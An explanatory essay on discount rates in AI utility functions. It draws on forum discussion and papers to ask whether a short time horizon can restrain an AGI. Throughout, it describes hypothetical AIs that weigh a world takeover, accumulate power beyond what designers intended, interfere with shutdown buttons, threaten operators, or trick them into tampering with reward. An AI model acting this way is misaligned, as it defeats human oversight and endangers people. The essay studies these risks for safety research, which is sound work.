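# The discount rate in an AI's utility function: fixed by designers or changed by optimisation

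## What a discount rate does and where in an AI system it can sit

A discount rate is the share of its weight that an outcome loses for each unit of time it lies in the future. Economists use discount rates to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, and computer scientists use them in programs that learn from reward. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophy paper, traces the usual model to Paul Samuelson and Frank Ramsey in the early twentieth century. People tend to want good outcomes sooner and bad ones later, so the model gives an outcome less weight the later it comes. For simplicity, Samuelson proposed a constant rate.

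In AI, the thing that makes the decisions is an agent: a program that picks an action, observes what follows, and picks again. Its goal can take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each result a number, with higher numbers for better results. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe the standard setting. Time runs in steps. At every step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that names an action for every possible history, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of weighted rewards. If $u_t$ is the utility that arrives $t$ steps from now, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, that sum is

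$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t u_t = u_0 + \gamma u_1 + \gamma^2 u_2 + \cdots$$

Without γ, if an agent might run forever, the total rewards of two policies that each earn something at every step can both be infinite, so the totals can't be used to rank the policies. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

With γ = 0.9, the discount rate is 1 − γ, or 10% per step. A result one step away has 0.9 of its full weight, and a result two steps away has 0.81. The weight halves about every 6.6 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9), which is the half-life. An agent choosing between 1 unit now and 2 units later will wait five steps for the 2 units, since 2 × 0.59 is more than 1, but it won't wait eight, since 2 × 0.43 is less. After ten half-lives, roughly 66 steps, a result keeps about a thousandth of its weight. At γ = 0.99 the half-life is 69 steps, so a small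 change in γ near 1 greatly changes how long an agent is willing to wait.

These figures mean little without the length of a step. A half-life of 6.6 steps is about a week if each step is a day, but less than a tenth of a second if each step is a hundredth of a second. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a post on LessWrong (a web forum about reasoning and AI), mentions agent designs with discount rates of 90% per second or more, which means a half-life of about 0.3 seconds or less.

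### Other discount curves

Nothing in the definition of an agent forces the weights to follow powers of γ. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent have a fresh list of weights at every age, and they give formulas for the common cases. Write $k$ for the present step and $t$ for the step at which a result arrives:

| Discount | Weight, at step $k$, of a result at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Exponential (also called geometric) | $\gamma^{t-k}$ |
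| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ |
| Constant horizon | 1 if $t-k < H$, otherwise 0 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t < m$, otherwise 0 |

In the hyperbolic formula, a smaller κ makes the agent more far-sighted. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. With κ = 0.1, a result loses half its weight over the first ten steps, as it would under an exponential discount with a half-life of ten. At a hundred steps, the hyperbolic weight is still 1/11, while the exponential weight is about 1/1000. The hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity, so the problem with endless rewards returns. Lattimore and Hutter mention that raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 fixes this.

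The discounts in the first three rows of the table depend only on the delay $t-k$. These are sliding discounts, which the agent measures from its current time step. A fixed lifetime is an anchored discount, because the cut-off $m$ is a date that stays the same as time passes. For example, an agent with a constant horizon of 50 steps always looks 50 steps ahead, while an agent with a fixed lifetime of 50 steps looks 50 steps ahead at the start and only five steps ahead at step 45.

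(Lattimore and Hutter actually write the exponential discount as $\gamma^t$, counted from the agent's first step. At any given moment this multiplies every weight by the same number, and multiplying all the weights by one number never changes which policy comes out on top. Only the ratios between weights matter to the agent's choices.)

The difference between sliding and anchored discounts matters in practice in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. One way to imitate a hyperbolic discount is to learn values under several different γ's and average them with suitable weights. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that if a policy built this way depends only on the current state of the world, it pursues an objective that resets at every step and need not be optimal for any single fixed objective. For an agent to follow one fixed objective under an arbitrary discount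 curve, its representation of the current state has to include how much time has passed.

### The question on LessWrong

All of this assumes that the discount stays as it was set. Whether it would came up on the same forum, in the discussion under *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*. In that post, the user EulersApprentice suggested giving prototype AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or systems that match people across most mental work) a half-life of utility much shorter than a human's, so that a slow scheme to take over the world would be worth too little to start.

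One commenter doubted that the discount rate would be set by designers "as opposed to being optimized for real-world effect". The commenter argued that a competent AGI would notice an artificial limit thwarting its goals and work to correct it, and guessed that the limit would feel to the AGI like akrasia, or weakness of will.

Akrasia is an old philosophical word for acting against one's own better judgement. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, an earlier essay on LessWrong, links it to discounting. Its writer plans, a month ahead, to go to bed on time and wake up rested, but expects to stay up reading comments when the evening comes. The writer blames a hyperbolic discount, which makes the enjoyment of reading outweigh a rested morning once the evening is close. The commenter's comparison therefore suggests that a person with akrasia has a considered view of what would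 be best, and that impatience is separate from that view and interferes with acting on it.

A second commenter asked whether the AGI would really do this. The commenter thought it would if the designers had tacked the discount on badly, but not if the discount was part of the utility function itself, because removing it would only produce future payoffs that the AGI doesn't care about. EulersApprentice agreed, calling the discount "not a shackle, per se, but a specification of the utility function". An AI that wants results now would sacrifice some of them by making itself patient, so it would leave its discount alone.

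EulersApprentice did add the condition that the weights be self-similar over time. If results in 10 seconds are worth twice as much as results in 20 seconds, then results in 10 minutes and 10 seconds must be worth twice as much as results in 10 minutes and 20 seconds. EulersApprentice wrote that an AI whose weights broke this rule would alter itself to bring its future self into line with its present self. The second commenter, who had been talking about hyperbolic discounting, now noticed that the rule describes the exponential curve. Under an exponential discount with a half-life of ten seconds, both ratios are exactly 2. Under a weight of 1/t, the simplest hyperbola, the first ratio is 2 and the second is 620/610, or about 1.02. By this point nobody in the thread was claiming that an AI would leave every kind of discount unchanged, and the remaining disagreement was about exponential ones.

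The first commenter then shifted to asking whether the discount is correct, in the sense of matching what the AI's creators want for the future. The commenter thought it was fine as a limit on early prototypes, "but if it's not actually backed by truth, it won't last". A reply pointed out that code doesn't include its programmers' wishes unless they program them in. The second commenter distinguished the claim that a competent AGI would remove its discount from the claim that an AGI with such a discount would serve its creators' goals badly. The second commenter accepted the latter claim but said it had no bearing on what the AGI would do. The first commenter agreed that the claims were different, but still suspected that they would eventually lead to the same result, because a system that optimises less well would be replaced by one that optimises better.

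A good part of this disagreement is about what the word "discount" refers to. The first commenter sees the discount as an obstacle between the AGI and its goals, while EulersApprentice counts the weights on time as part of those goals. Someone could build either kind of machine.

### Goal, planner and training algorithm

Suppose an AI runs an orchard. Replanting one field would reduce this year's harvest by 100 crates and add 20 crates a year, indefinitely, starting eight years from now. With γ = 0.9 per year, the extra fruit is worth about 86 crates today, so the system keeps the old trees. With no discount, five of the larger harvests make up for the loss.

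The company could put γ in the goal. The utility function is then the sum of each year's crates multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so a crate in eight years is worth 0.43 of a crate today to the system. The designers can change the discount by writing a different utility function. Lattimore and Hutter count this as a point in favour of an explicit discount, since it gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is. The system can also change the discount itself if it can rewrite its own program (self-modification). It would compare the two versions of itself using the goal it has when it decides, which includes γ.

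The company could instead put γ in the planner, the procedure that searches through possible actions and picks one. The goal is then to produce as many crates as possible over the orchard's life, with every year counting the same. The planner multiplies distant harvests by $\gamma^t$ for practical reasons, perhaps because forecasts eight years out are poor or because the search has to end at some point. Many game-playing programs, for example, look a fixed number of moves ahead, which Lattimore and Hutter classify as a constant-horizon discount, although under the rules of the game a win on move forty is as good as a win on move ten. Engineers can change this sort of discount by giving the planner more computing time or better forecasts. A self-modifying system could change it too, and it would compare the old and new planners by total crates, a measure that doesn't include γ.

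The first commenter's description fits a discount rate in the planner much better than one in the goal. The same is true of a comment under *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, which calls discounting "strictly a heuristic", a rough allowance for uncertainty by an agent that can't calculate the future precisely. The comment predicts that self-modifying agents will soon correct their discounting wherever it interferes with their goals. It compares them to investors, most of whom, it says, lengthen their time horizons ten- to a hundredfold after a little education. These investors already wanted to be rich in old age but were planning badly for it.

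An orchard system can also turn down the replanting without any discount in its program. Suppose a disease has a 10% chance each year of killing every tree. The chance that the trees are alive in year $t$ is then $0.9^t$, and a system that counts all crates equally will weight the year-eight harvest by the same 0.43. Lattimore and Hutter mention a version of this as a philosophical justification for exponential discounting, in which the agent itself dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. They also report an argument that explicit discounts are unnecessary because the environment can already contain every reason for haste. The behaviour looks the same from outside, but this haste depends on a belief about the orchard, and it should disappear when someone finds a cure for the disease, without anyone editing the system's goal or planner.

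The last place γ can sit is the training algorithm. Most current AI systems get their behaviour from training, so the company might never write down a utility function. It would run a neural network through thousands of simulated orchards, and after each run a training algorithm would adjust the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. To credit an action for harvests that came years later, the algorithm commonly uses a discounted sum. γ is then a setting of the procedure that produces the agent. The finished network may contain no number that corresponds to γ, and one would have to test the network to find out how it weighs early fruit against late fruit.

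The agent normally doesn't control this γ. The company's engineers can set it by hand before a training run, or leave the choice to an outer optimiser, a process that tries different settings, scores the resulting agents, and keeps the settings that do best. A network in training usually has no access to the program that is adjusting it, so it can't change γ, whatever its goals are. The first commenter's phrase about a rate "optimized for real-world effect" describes the outer optimiser's choice almost literally, except that the optimising happens outside the AI and uses whatever score the engineers chose.

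## Why designers would build in a short horizon and how they would choose the rate

A designer may set γ below 1 only to make sure that the agent has a best policy. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward. The reward is 1/2 if it stops at once, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on towards 1. Without a discount, waiting one more step is always better, so no stopping time is best, and an agent that kept waiting would never collect anything. With γ = 0.9, the first four options are worth 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so the agent waits two steps and stops. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists in every environment if the discount weights have a finite sum. If they don't, the proof only covers environments where the rewards still to come shrink towards zero.

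A discount also shortens the agent's search. Under an exponential discount, everything after step $n$ has a share $\gamma^n$ of the total weight. At γ = 0.9 this share falls below 1% after 44 steps, so a planner that ignores everything later loses at most 1% of the largest possible total. At γ = 0.99 the planner must look 459 steps ahead for the same guarantee. With two possible actions at each step, there are about 18 trillion sequences of 44 actions and more than $10^{138}$ sequences of 459. Designers who want a discount only to shorten the search could put it in the planner rather than in the utility function, since they don't object to the AI caring about distant results.

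Designers who want restraint need a slow, ambitious plan to look worthless to the AI. That requires direct control, which Lattimore and Hutter think an explicit discount provides. Earlier work by Shane Legg and Hutter took the contrary view that an agent's reasons for haste can all come from its environment. Lattimore and Hutter find this view elegant, and it allows more complicated preferences about timing than a list of weights does. But an agent capable of taking over the world could presumably change its environment, and its reasons for haste along with it. An explicit discount therefore looks like the better tool for restraint, as long as the agent doesn't change it.

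### A hundred half-lives

EulersApprentice chose a rate by estimating how much a takeover could be worth to an AI that wants paperclips. The AI could spend ten minutes making paperclips in the ordinary way, or it could make a ten-minute phone call to start a scheme that would take over the world in about half a year and yield octillions of paperclips. Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. EulersApprentice added a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed, and valued the takeover at roughly 10³⁰ times ordinary production. Discounting halves that value every half-life, and since 10³⁰ is close to 2¹⁰⁰, 100 half-lives cancel the advantage. If the fastest possible takeover needs longer than that, the AI does better by making paperclips in the ordinary way.

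If the prize is $R$ times what the AI gives up to pursue it, discounting makes the two equal in value after $\log_2 R$ half-lives. With a half-life of one day, the half-year scheme would produce its 10³⁰ paperclips 182 half-lives from now, so they are worth about 10⁻²⁵ of a paperclip today. EulersApprentice thought that an AGI with a half-life of one second wouldn't end human civilisation, since it would have to do so in under two minutes.

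Because of the logarithm, misjudging the size of the prize matters little. A prize a million times larger requires only 20 more half-lives of discounting. Misjudging speed matters much more. If the designers expect a takeover to take at least half a year, they can allow a half-life of up to 1.8 days, but if the AI could do it in a week, the limit is 1.7 hours.

EulersApprentice meant the short half-life for prototypes. Developers would lengthen it gradually, as they became more confident that they had taught the AI not to kill people, until the finished AGI had a half-life like a human's. But good behaviour at one half-life may be little evidence of how the AI will behave at the next. In the example, the scheme isn't worth starting at a half-life of 1.8 days, but it is at 1.9 days. At a half-life of one day, an AI would make paperclips whether or not it would ever be willing to take over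 the world. The developers would need some other way to find out whether it was willing, perhaps by watching what it does when it has small, quick opportunities to take things it shouldn't.

### Free steps, growth and long odds

The estimate compares the value of the takeover with what the AI gives up to attempt it. A commenter in the thread pointed out that if the AI gives up nothing by starting the plan, it will start it anyway. A discount can make 10³⁰ paperclips worth very little, but it can't make their value negative. For example, an AI that has run out of wire could make the phone call while it waits for a delivery, and give up nothing by doing so.

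This objection is narrow, because even a very small loss is enough to restore the estimate. If the AI loses a billionth of a paperclip by making the call, the threshold rises only from 100 half-lives to 130, and the half-year scheme is still not worth starting at a half-life of one day. The cases to worry about are ties, such as when two ways to do a job are equally quick but one leaves the AI with access to more machines. The AI then loses nothing by choosing that one.

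Growth is a more serious problem. Suppose the AI can spend its power on making paperclips or on gaining more power, but not on both at once. While it invests, its power grows at a continuous rate $g$, and its discount reduces the value of later results at a continuous rate δ. It starts with enough power to make $P$ paperclips a day. If it invests for a time $T$ and then makes paperclips forever, the result is worth

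$$\int_T^{\infty} P e^{gT} e^{-\delta t}\,dt = \frac{P}{\delta}\, e^{(g-\delta)T}$$

Making paperclips from the start is worth $P/\delta$. Investing therefore multiplies the value by $e^{(g-\delta)T}$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $g > \delta$. So the AI will invest if its power doubles in less than one half-life.

If the discount has a half-life of one day and the AI's power doubles every 20 hours, a month of investment gives 36 doublings against 30 halvings, so the AI ends up 64 times better off than if it had acted immediately. If its power doubles every 30 hours, the month gives only 24 doublings, and the AI ends up with 1/64 of what it could have had. As long as growth outpaces the discount, waiting longer is better, so the AI will keep investing until its growth slows down.

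For steady growth this agrees with EulersApprentice's estimate. A prize of 10³⁰ takes about a hundred doublings, and these take less than 100 half-lives exactly when each doubling takes less than one half-life. The estimate can fail when growth is uneven. Suppose an AI with a half-life of one day can double its power ten times on the first day, by copying itself onto rented computers, and only once a month after that. A complete takeover would need another 90 months, so the AI is safe by the estimate. But the first day's growth multiplies its output by 1,024, while waiting a day only halves the value of that output. The AI would therefore grow for a day before making paperclips, and would end up with a thousand times the power its designers meant it to have. So the designers have to compare the half-life with the growth available over every period starting now, including short ones.

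The calculation also assumes that investing means making fewer paperclips in the meantime. If the same activity produces both paperclips and power, the AI gives up nothing by growing, so the discount doesn't slow its growth. A sequence of short-term plans can become dangerous in this way, as the thread also pointed out. Suppose an AI with a half-life of ten minutes can take over one more machine with a few seconds' work, which raises its output by 5%. The extra output makes up for the lost time almost at once. At ten minutes per step, a hundred such steps multiply its output by 131 in less than 17 hours, although the AI never planned that far ahead.

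A short horizon also makes an AI careless about harm. One commenter imagined it throwing a brick because it wanted to, without caring that the brick would hit someone in the face two seconds later. With a half-life of a tenth of a second, the AI would give the injury about a millionth of its full weight. For the same reason, the prospect of a shutdown next week wouldn't deter it.

Some payoffs are so large that no practical discount cancels them. A commenter suggested that an AGI might see a 0.0001% chance of creating a parallel universe with 3^^^3 paperclips in it, and would pursue it. (The number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion levels high.) Odds of one in a million reduce the plan's expected value only as much as a delay of 20 half-lives would. Even a wait of a million years, with a half-life of one second, makes no noticeable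 difference to a number that large.

The commenter's remedies were to hardcode a belief that vast universes and time travel are impossible, and to use a utility function that maxes out at, say, ten paperclips. With that cap, the most the AI can gain is ten times the value of one paperclip, and four half-lives of discounting more than cancel that. The cap seems to matter more here than the discount. The commenter would also have the AI optimise less hard and pay a penalty for its impact on the world. Each safeguard rests on a shaky assumption, but a disaster would require all of them to fail. Even so, the commenter wasn't sure why anyone would build such an AI, because developers who understood it well enough to call it safe might learn little from turning it on.

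### A cube on a desk

EulersApprentice's rate depends on a guess about how fast an AI could take over. Designers can also start from what they want the AI to care about and when. In 2026, in a discussion about giving AIs preferences that people can cheaply satisfy, a commenter proposed an AI that cares how long a tungsten cube stays on a particular person's desk, with a discount of about 21% a year. Its utility function would be

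$$U = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-\lambda t} c(t)\,dt, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{3} \approx 0.231$$

where $t$ is in years, and $c(t)$ is 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 otherwise. Over a full year the weight falls by $1 - e^{-0.231}$, which is the 21%. The half-life is three years, the length of time for which the commenter expected people to use the AI. Half of the possible value therefore falls within the deployment and half in the rest of history.

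A designer can use the same method to put any share $s$ of the value into the first $T$ years by setting $\lambda = -\ln(1-s)/T$. For example, putting 90% of the value into the first three years requires a λ of about 0.77 per year, or a half-life of about eleven months.

A half-life of three years would be nearly useless for restraining a paperclip maker, since the 100-half-lives estimate would rule out only takeovers that took more than 300 years. An AI whose goal is to keep a cube on a desk has much less to gain from power, because it can't do better than having the cube there all the time. If the developers kept the cube there for three years and then threw it away, the AI would get half of the possible total without a takeover. A takeover could at most double that, compared with a factor of 10³⁰ for the paperclip maker. The developers could remove most of that incentive by promising to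 leave the cube where it is, though an AI that doubted them would still gain something from guarding the desk.

The discussion had started with a different easily satisfied preference, for near-term reward. The commenter thought the cube had two advantages over reward. Developers could satisfy a preference for it without worrying about the effect on training and deployment, and it would be less philosophically messy to say how much cube-value a given future contains. But the commenter expected AIs to crave reward anyway, and thought it would be easier to build an AI that intensely craved reward than one that craved the cube. The commenter guessed that this difference in ease was decisive. If so, the cube is mainly useful as an example of how to derive a discount rate.

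### Patience and the off switch

Restraint makes an agent somewhat less useful to its designers. But Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with a shutdown button that people may press.

The proof represents the agent's success at each step by a number. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ is a life in which the agent scores 6, then 2, then shuts down at the third step. The agent's preferences have to be complete, so that it ranks any two lives or counts them as equal, and transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. They can't depend on which other options are available, and two lives with the same scores and the same time of shutdown have to count as equal. The agent also has to be at least minimally patient. There must be at least one life in which it would give up some early score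 for a higher later score, and wouldn't accept a higher early score if the later score fell far enough.

The next comparison is between that life and the same life cut short by the button. If the agent prefers to carry on, then by transitivity it also prefers the improved life to being shut down. The improved life has a lower early score, so the agent will accept an early loss to keep the button unpressed. If the agent prefers to be shut down, it must also prefer shutdown to the life with the higher early score, so it will give up that extra score to get the button pressed. If it is indifferent between carrying on and shutting down, both conclusions follow. The argument is valid given the assumptions, whatever the shape of the discount curve.

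Thornley illustrates the result with an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, the agent should at least prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Such an agent will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown at the second step, so that it can discover 101 facts then. Under an exponential discount, a γ of only about 0.5 is enough to produce this preference. If the agent expects to discover $N$ facts at every step forever, a shutdown at the next step means losing facts with a present discounted value of $N\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This loss is equivalent to $N$ facts now at γ = 0.5, $9N$ at γ = 0.9 and $99N$ at γ = 0.99.

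Thornley considers it promising to train agents to be impatient by rewarding later results less, but doubts that this can make them both safe and useful. An agent with no patience at all would care only about its next step, and would probably appear to flail. Any more patient agent will sometimes give up something to interfere with the button, so its designers have to make sure that interfering always requires giving up more than the agent is willing to. As with the free phone call, a short horizon won't stop the agent if it can disable the button by giving up little enough.

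Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical of the broader case that dangerous AIs would be hard to shut down. Thorstad argues, against Thornley, that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end in catastrophe, so an agent that cares about catastrophes, or about what people want, may prefer to comply. This argument targets another of Thornley's theorems. The one about patience survives, since it already covers agents that prefer to be shut down. But Thorstad's argument also seems weaker for impatient agents. At a half-life of one day, the same discount that makes a slow takeover unattractive gives almost no weight to a catastrophe half a year away, so a warning about it gives the agent almost no reason to stop.

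Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which γ matters directly. Their agent is in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or go on to states that it can revisit forever. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice and γ is high enough, swapping the rewards for shutting down and for one of the revisitable states makes shutting down no longer best. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce the original or the swapped reward function, and conclude that such agents would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models do apply what they have learned to new cases. A low γ would also weaken the argument, because being able to revisit a state forever adds little if later visits hardly count.

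### One episode at a time

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose horizon ends at an event, instead of one that discounts reward gradually over time. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses its text to maximise only the reward it expects in the current episode. The episode has a time limit, but it ends early if the operator opens the door, and every remaining step then gives a reward of 0. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it was trying to get, so power outside the room is no use to it.

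BoMAI gives every step in the episode a discount weight of 1 and everything afterwards a weight of 0. This deals with several of the objections in the thread. An exponential discount leaves a distant takeover with a small value, which is enough to justify a step towards it that sacrifices nothing, but BoMAI gives the takeover no value at all, however fast the payoff grows. And since the reward for each step is at most 1, an episode of 100 steps can't yield more than 100, so BoMAI has no astronomical reward to pursue.

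But a weight of zero only makes BoMAI indifferent to the outside world, so it might still harm it. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can only act outside through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

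BoMAI can work on long-term problems despite its short horizon because its reward depends on the operator's judgement rather than on long-term results. An operator can reward a promising research plan today even if the research will take ten years. To learn, BoMAI lets a human mentor choose its actions during some episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it asks for the mentor less and less often. Relying on the operator's judgement avoids part of the drawback that Thornley describes, but it rewards BoMAI for being convincing, and the operator may not notice when a convincing answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a failure that developers can fix by trial and error. For example, the operators could ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

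BoMAI's safety also depends on what it learns about where its rewards come from. It might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change that number. Outside power would be useful again, even though BoMAI would still be maximising only the current episode's reward. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make it favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that as the penalty on memory becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1.

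That guarantee covers only the long run. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that by the time BoMAI knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it would long since have learned that opening the door ends its rewards. Nobody can test this on BoMAI itself, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds to choose its actions.

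## Why an agent that discounts exponentially would keep its discount

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can follow either of two plans. Plan S pays 1 unit of utility at every step from now on. Plan L pays nothing for 20 steps and then 5 units at every step. The plans are worth

$$V_S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_L = \frac{5\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9, S is worth 10 and L about 6.1, so the agent follows S. An agent with γ = 0.99 would value S at 100 and L at about 409, and would follow L. The ranking of the plans reverses at γ ≈ 0.923, where $5\gamma^{20} = 1$.

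Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own γ. It can foresee that if it raised γ to 0.99, it would follow L from then on. But it makes this decision using γ = 0.9, at which L is worth 3.9 units less than S, so it leaves γ alone. The agent may know that it would value L at 409 after the change, but that valuation uses the new γ and adds nothing to the utility it expects under its current one.

The same argument applies to a more patient agent. If it started with γ = 0.99, it would refuse to lower γ to 0.9, because it would then follow S and lose about 309 units, as measured with γ = 0.99.

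In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the same argument about goals in general, claiming that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. One of his examples, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. It would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If the discount is part of the utility function, the agent has the same reason to protect it.

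In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro doubts that designers could stop a powerful system from modifying itself by locking its code or giving it a revulsion to change. If a modification served its goals, the system could build a proxy agent without the restriction and let the proxy do the work. But an agent with γ = 0.9 in its goal has no reason to build a proxy with γ = 0.99, which would pursue L. It would want its helpers and successors to discount as it does, so the designers don't need to lock its discount.

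### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns the argument into a theorem that covers discounts explicitly. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also chooses the program that will make its next choice. A program π, given the history $h$ of everything that has happened so far, therefore returns a pair: an action $a'$ and a next program $\pi'$. Its value is

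$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $u(h)$ is the utility of the present moment, and $v(\pi', ha')$ is the value of continuing with $\pi'$ after action $a'$, averaged over what the agent might observe next. The agent's own program, π\*, picks the action and next program with the highest value. Among the candidates could be a program that behaves exactly as an agent with γ = 0.99 would.

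Hibbard assumes that γ is the same at every step, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its program only for a strict gain, so it keeps its current program when a change would bring no gain. The last assumption follows Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Hibbard finds it reasonable because an agent has no reason to put effort into modifying itself if it gains nothing.

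Under these assumptions, π\* always chooses π\* as its next program. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some history the agent takes action $a'$ and hands over to a different program, π′. Because it keeps π\* in a tie, π′ must be worth strictly more than π\* would be after any action, including $a'$ itself.
2. The value after an action is an average over possible observations. So there must be at least one observation after which π′ is worth more than π\*.
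3. After that observation, the value of each program is the utility of the present moment plus γ times the value of what it chooses next. The present utility is the same for both programs, and so is γ, so both cancel. The action and successor that π′ chooses next must therefore be worth more than the ones that π\* chooses next.
4. But π\* chooses the best action and successor available, so this is impossible.

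Informally, on a new program's first turn, the old program could do anything the new one would, including handing over to the same successor, so the agent can't gain by being replaced early. In the example, a program that follows L is worth 6.1 and the agent's own program is worth 10, so switching brings no strict gain.

The cancellation in the third step depends on exponential discounting. The agent's total can be split into the present and everything after it:

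$$u_0 + \gamma u_1 + \gamma^2 u_2 + \cdots = u_0 + \gamma\,(u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \cdots)$$

The bracket is exactly the sum that the agent will maximise one step from now. The agent and its next self therefore agree about everything from the next step on, so the agent can leave later choices to its next self. With most other sliding discounts the two would disagree, which can give an agent a reason to rewrite its curve.

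Hibbard concludes that the agent won't choose to modify its utility function or its temporal discount. It can still replace a poor model of the world with a better one, Hibbard argues, because it improves its model by looking back at what has happened. It has to judge a change of goal or discount by the results it expects. In the orchard, the system could learn from harvest records that it had overestimated the risk of disease, but not that its γ of 0.9 ought to be 0.95.

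### Judging the change by the present discount

One could object that the proof assumes its result, because the formula for $v$ evaluates every candidate using only the agent's present γ. A program with γ = 0.99 is never evaluated using its own γ, so it predictably loses.

The conclusion does follow almost directly from the assumption. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls a similar agent's good performance by its original utility function "nearly tautological". Still, the assumption describes only how the agent makes choices, and the argument derives from it which program the agent will run later. Anyone who accepts that the agent uses γ = 0.9 to choose between S and L has already accepted the assumption, because rewriting γ is another action that leads to S or L. An agent that did change its discount would have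 to turn down L when offered it directly, and then turn itself into an agent that takes L.

It also isn't clear which other standard the agent should use. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AGI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by which leads to more paperclips, and that is probably the paperclip goal. An agent considering a new γ would likewise judge it by its current one.

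Some philosophers dispute that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time the goal is set back, the agent no longer has it. On this view, an agent that raised its γ from 0.9 to 0.99 and followed L would make no mistake at any later step, since L is the better plan under its new γ.

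A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that the mistake comes earlier. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. If she decides not to press it, she makes a choice that will prevent the blue wall while she still wants it. The criticism seems right for an agent that maximises a discounted sum, because the sum already includes the later steps and deciding to raise γ lowers it at the moment of decision.

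The two sides may not disagree much about what an AI would do. In the discussion, one of the paper's authors said that they weren't predicting that AIs would modify their goals, only denying that doing so would be irrational in the relevant sense. Another commenter distinguished between an agent that maximises the total value of future states as judged by its current values and one that judges each future state by the values it will have then. The commenter thought developers were likely to build the first kind, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't.

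Everitt and colleagues show how much depends on this difference. They let an agent make any change to itself at any time, and they compare three ways for it to evaluate the future:

- A realistic agent uses its current utility function, and expects its future actions to come from whatever program it installs.
- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then.
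- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but expects to go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to its own program.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) proves that a hedonistic agent, which judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, can do no better than to install one that always returns the maximum value of 1. For example, a chess program that submits its moves as text might find a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. A hedonistic program would use the bug to give itself maximum utility forever. A realistic program, which judges the future by its current utility function, would leave that function alone because it would foresee winning fewer games after the change.

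Everitt and colleagues keep γ fixed throughout, so their distinction must be extended to cover an agent that can change its discount. This is easy for a realistic agent, because a new γ affects the future only through the actions it leads to, and the agent already compares every program it could install, including those that act as if γ were 0.99.

For a hedonistic agent, one first has to decide what it means to score the future by a future discount. Raw totals are misleading, since a higher γ increases the total of any stream of positive rewards. Plan S goes from 10 to 100 although it pays exactly the same. Multiplying each total by 1 − γ removes this effect and gives a weighted average of the utility per step. S then scores 1 at every γ, while L scores $5\gamma^{20}$, which is 0.61 at γ = 0.9 and 4.09 at γ = 0.99. An agent that starts with γ = 0.9 would then see its options like this:

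| Type of agent | Average if it keeps 0.9 | Average if it switches to 0.99 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
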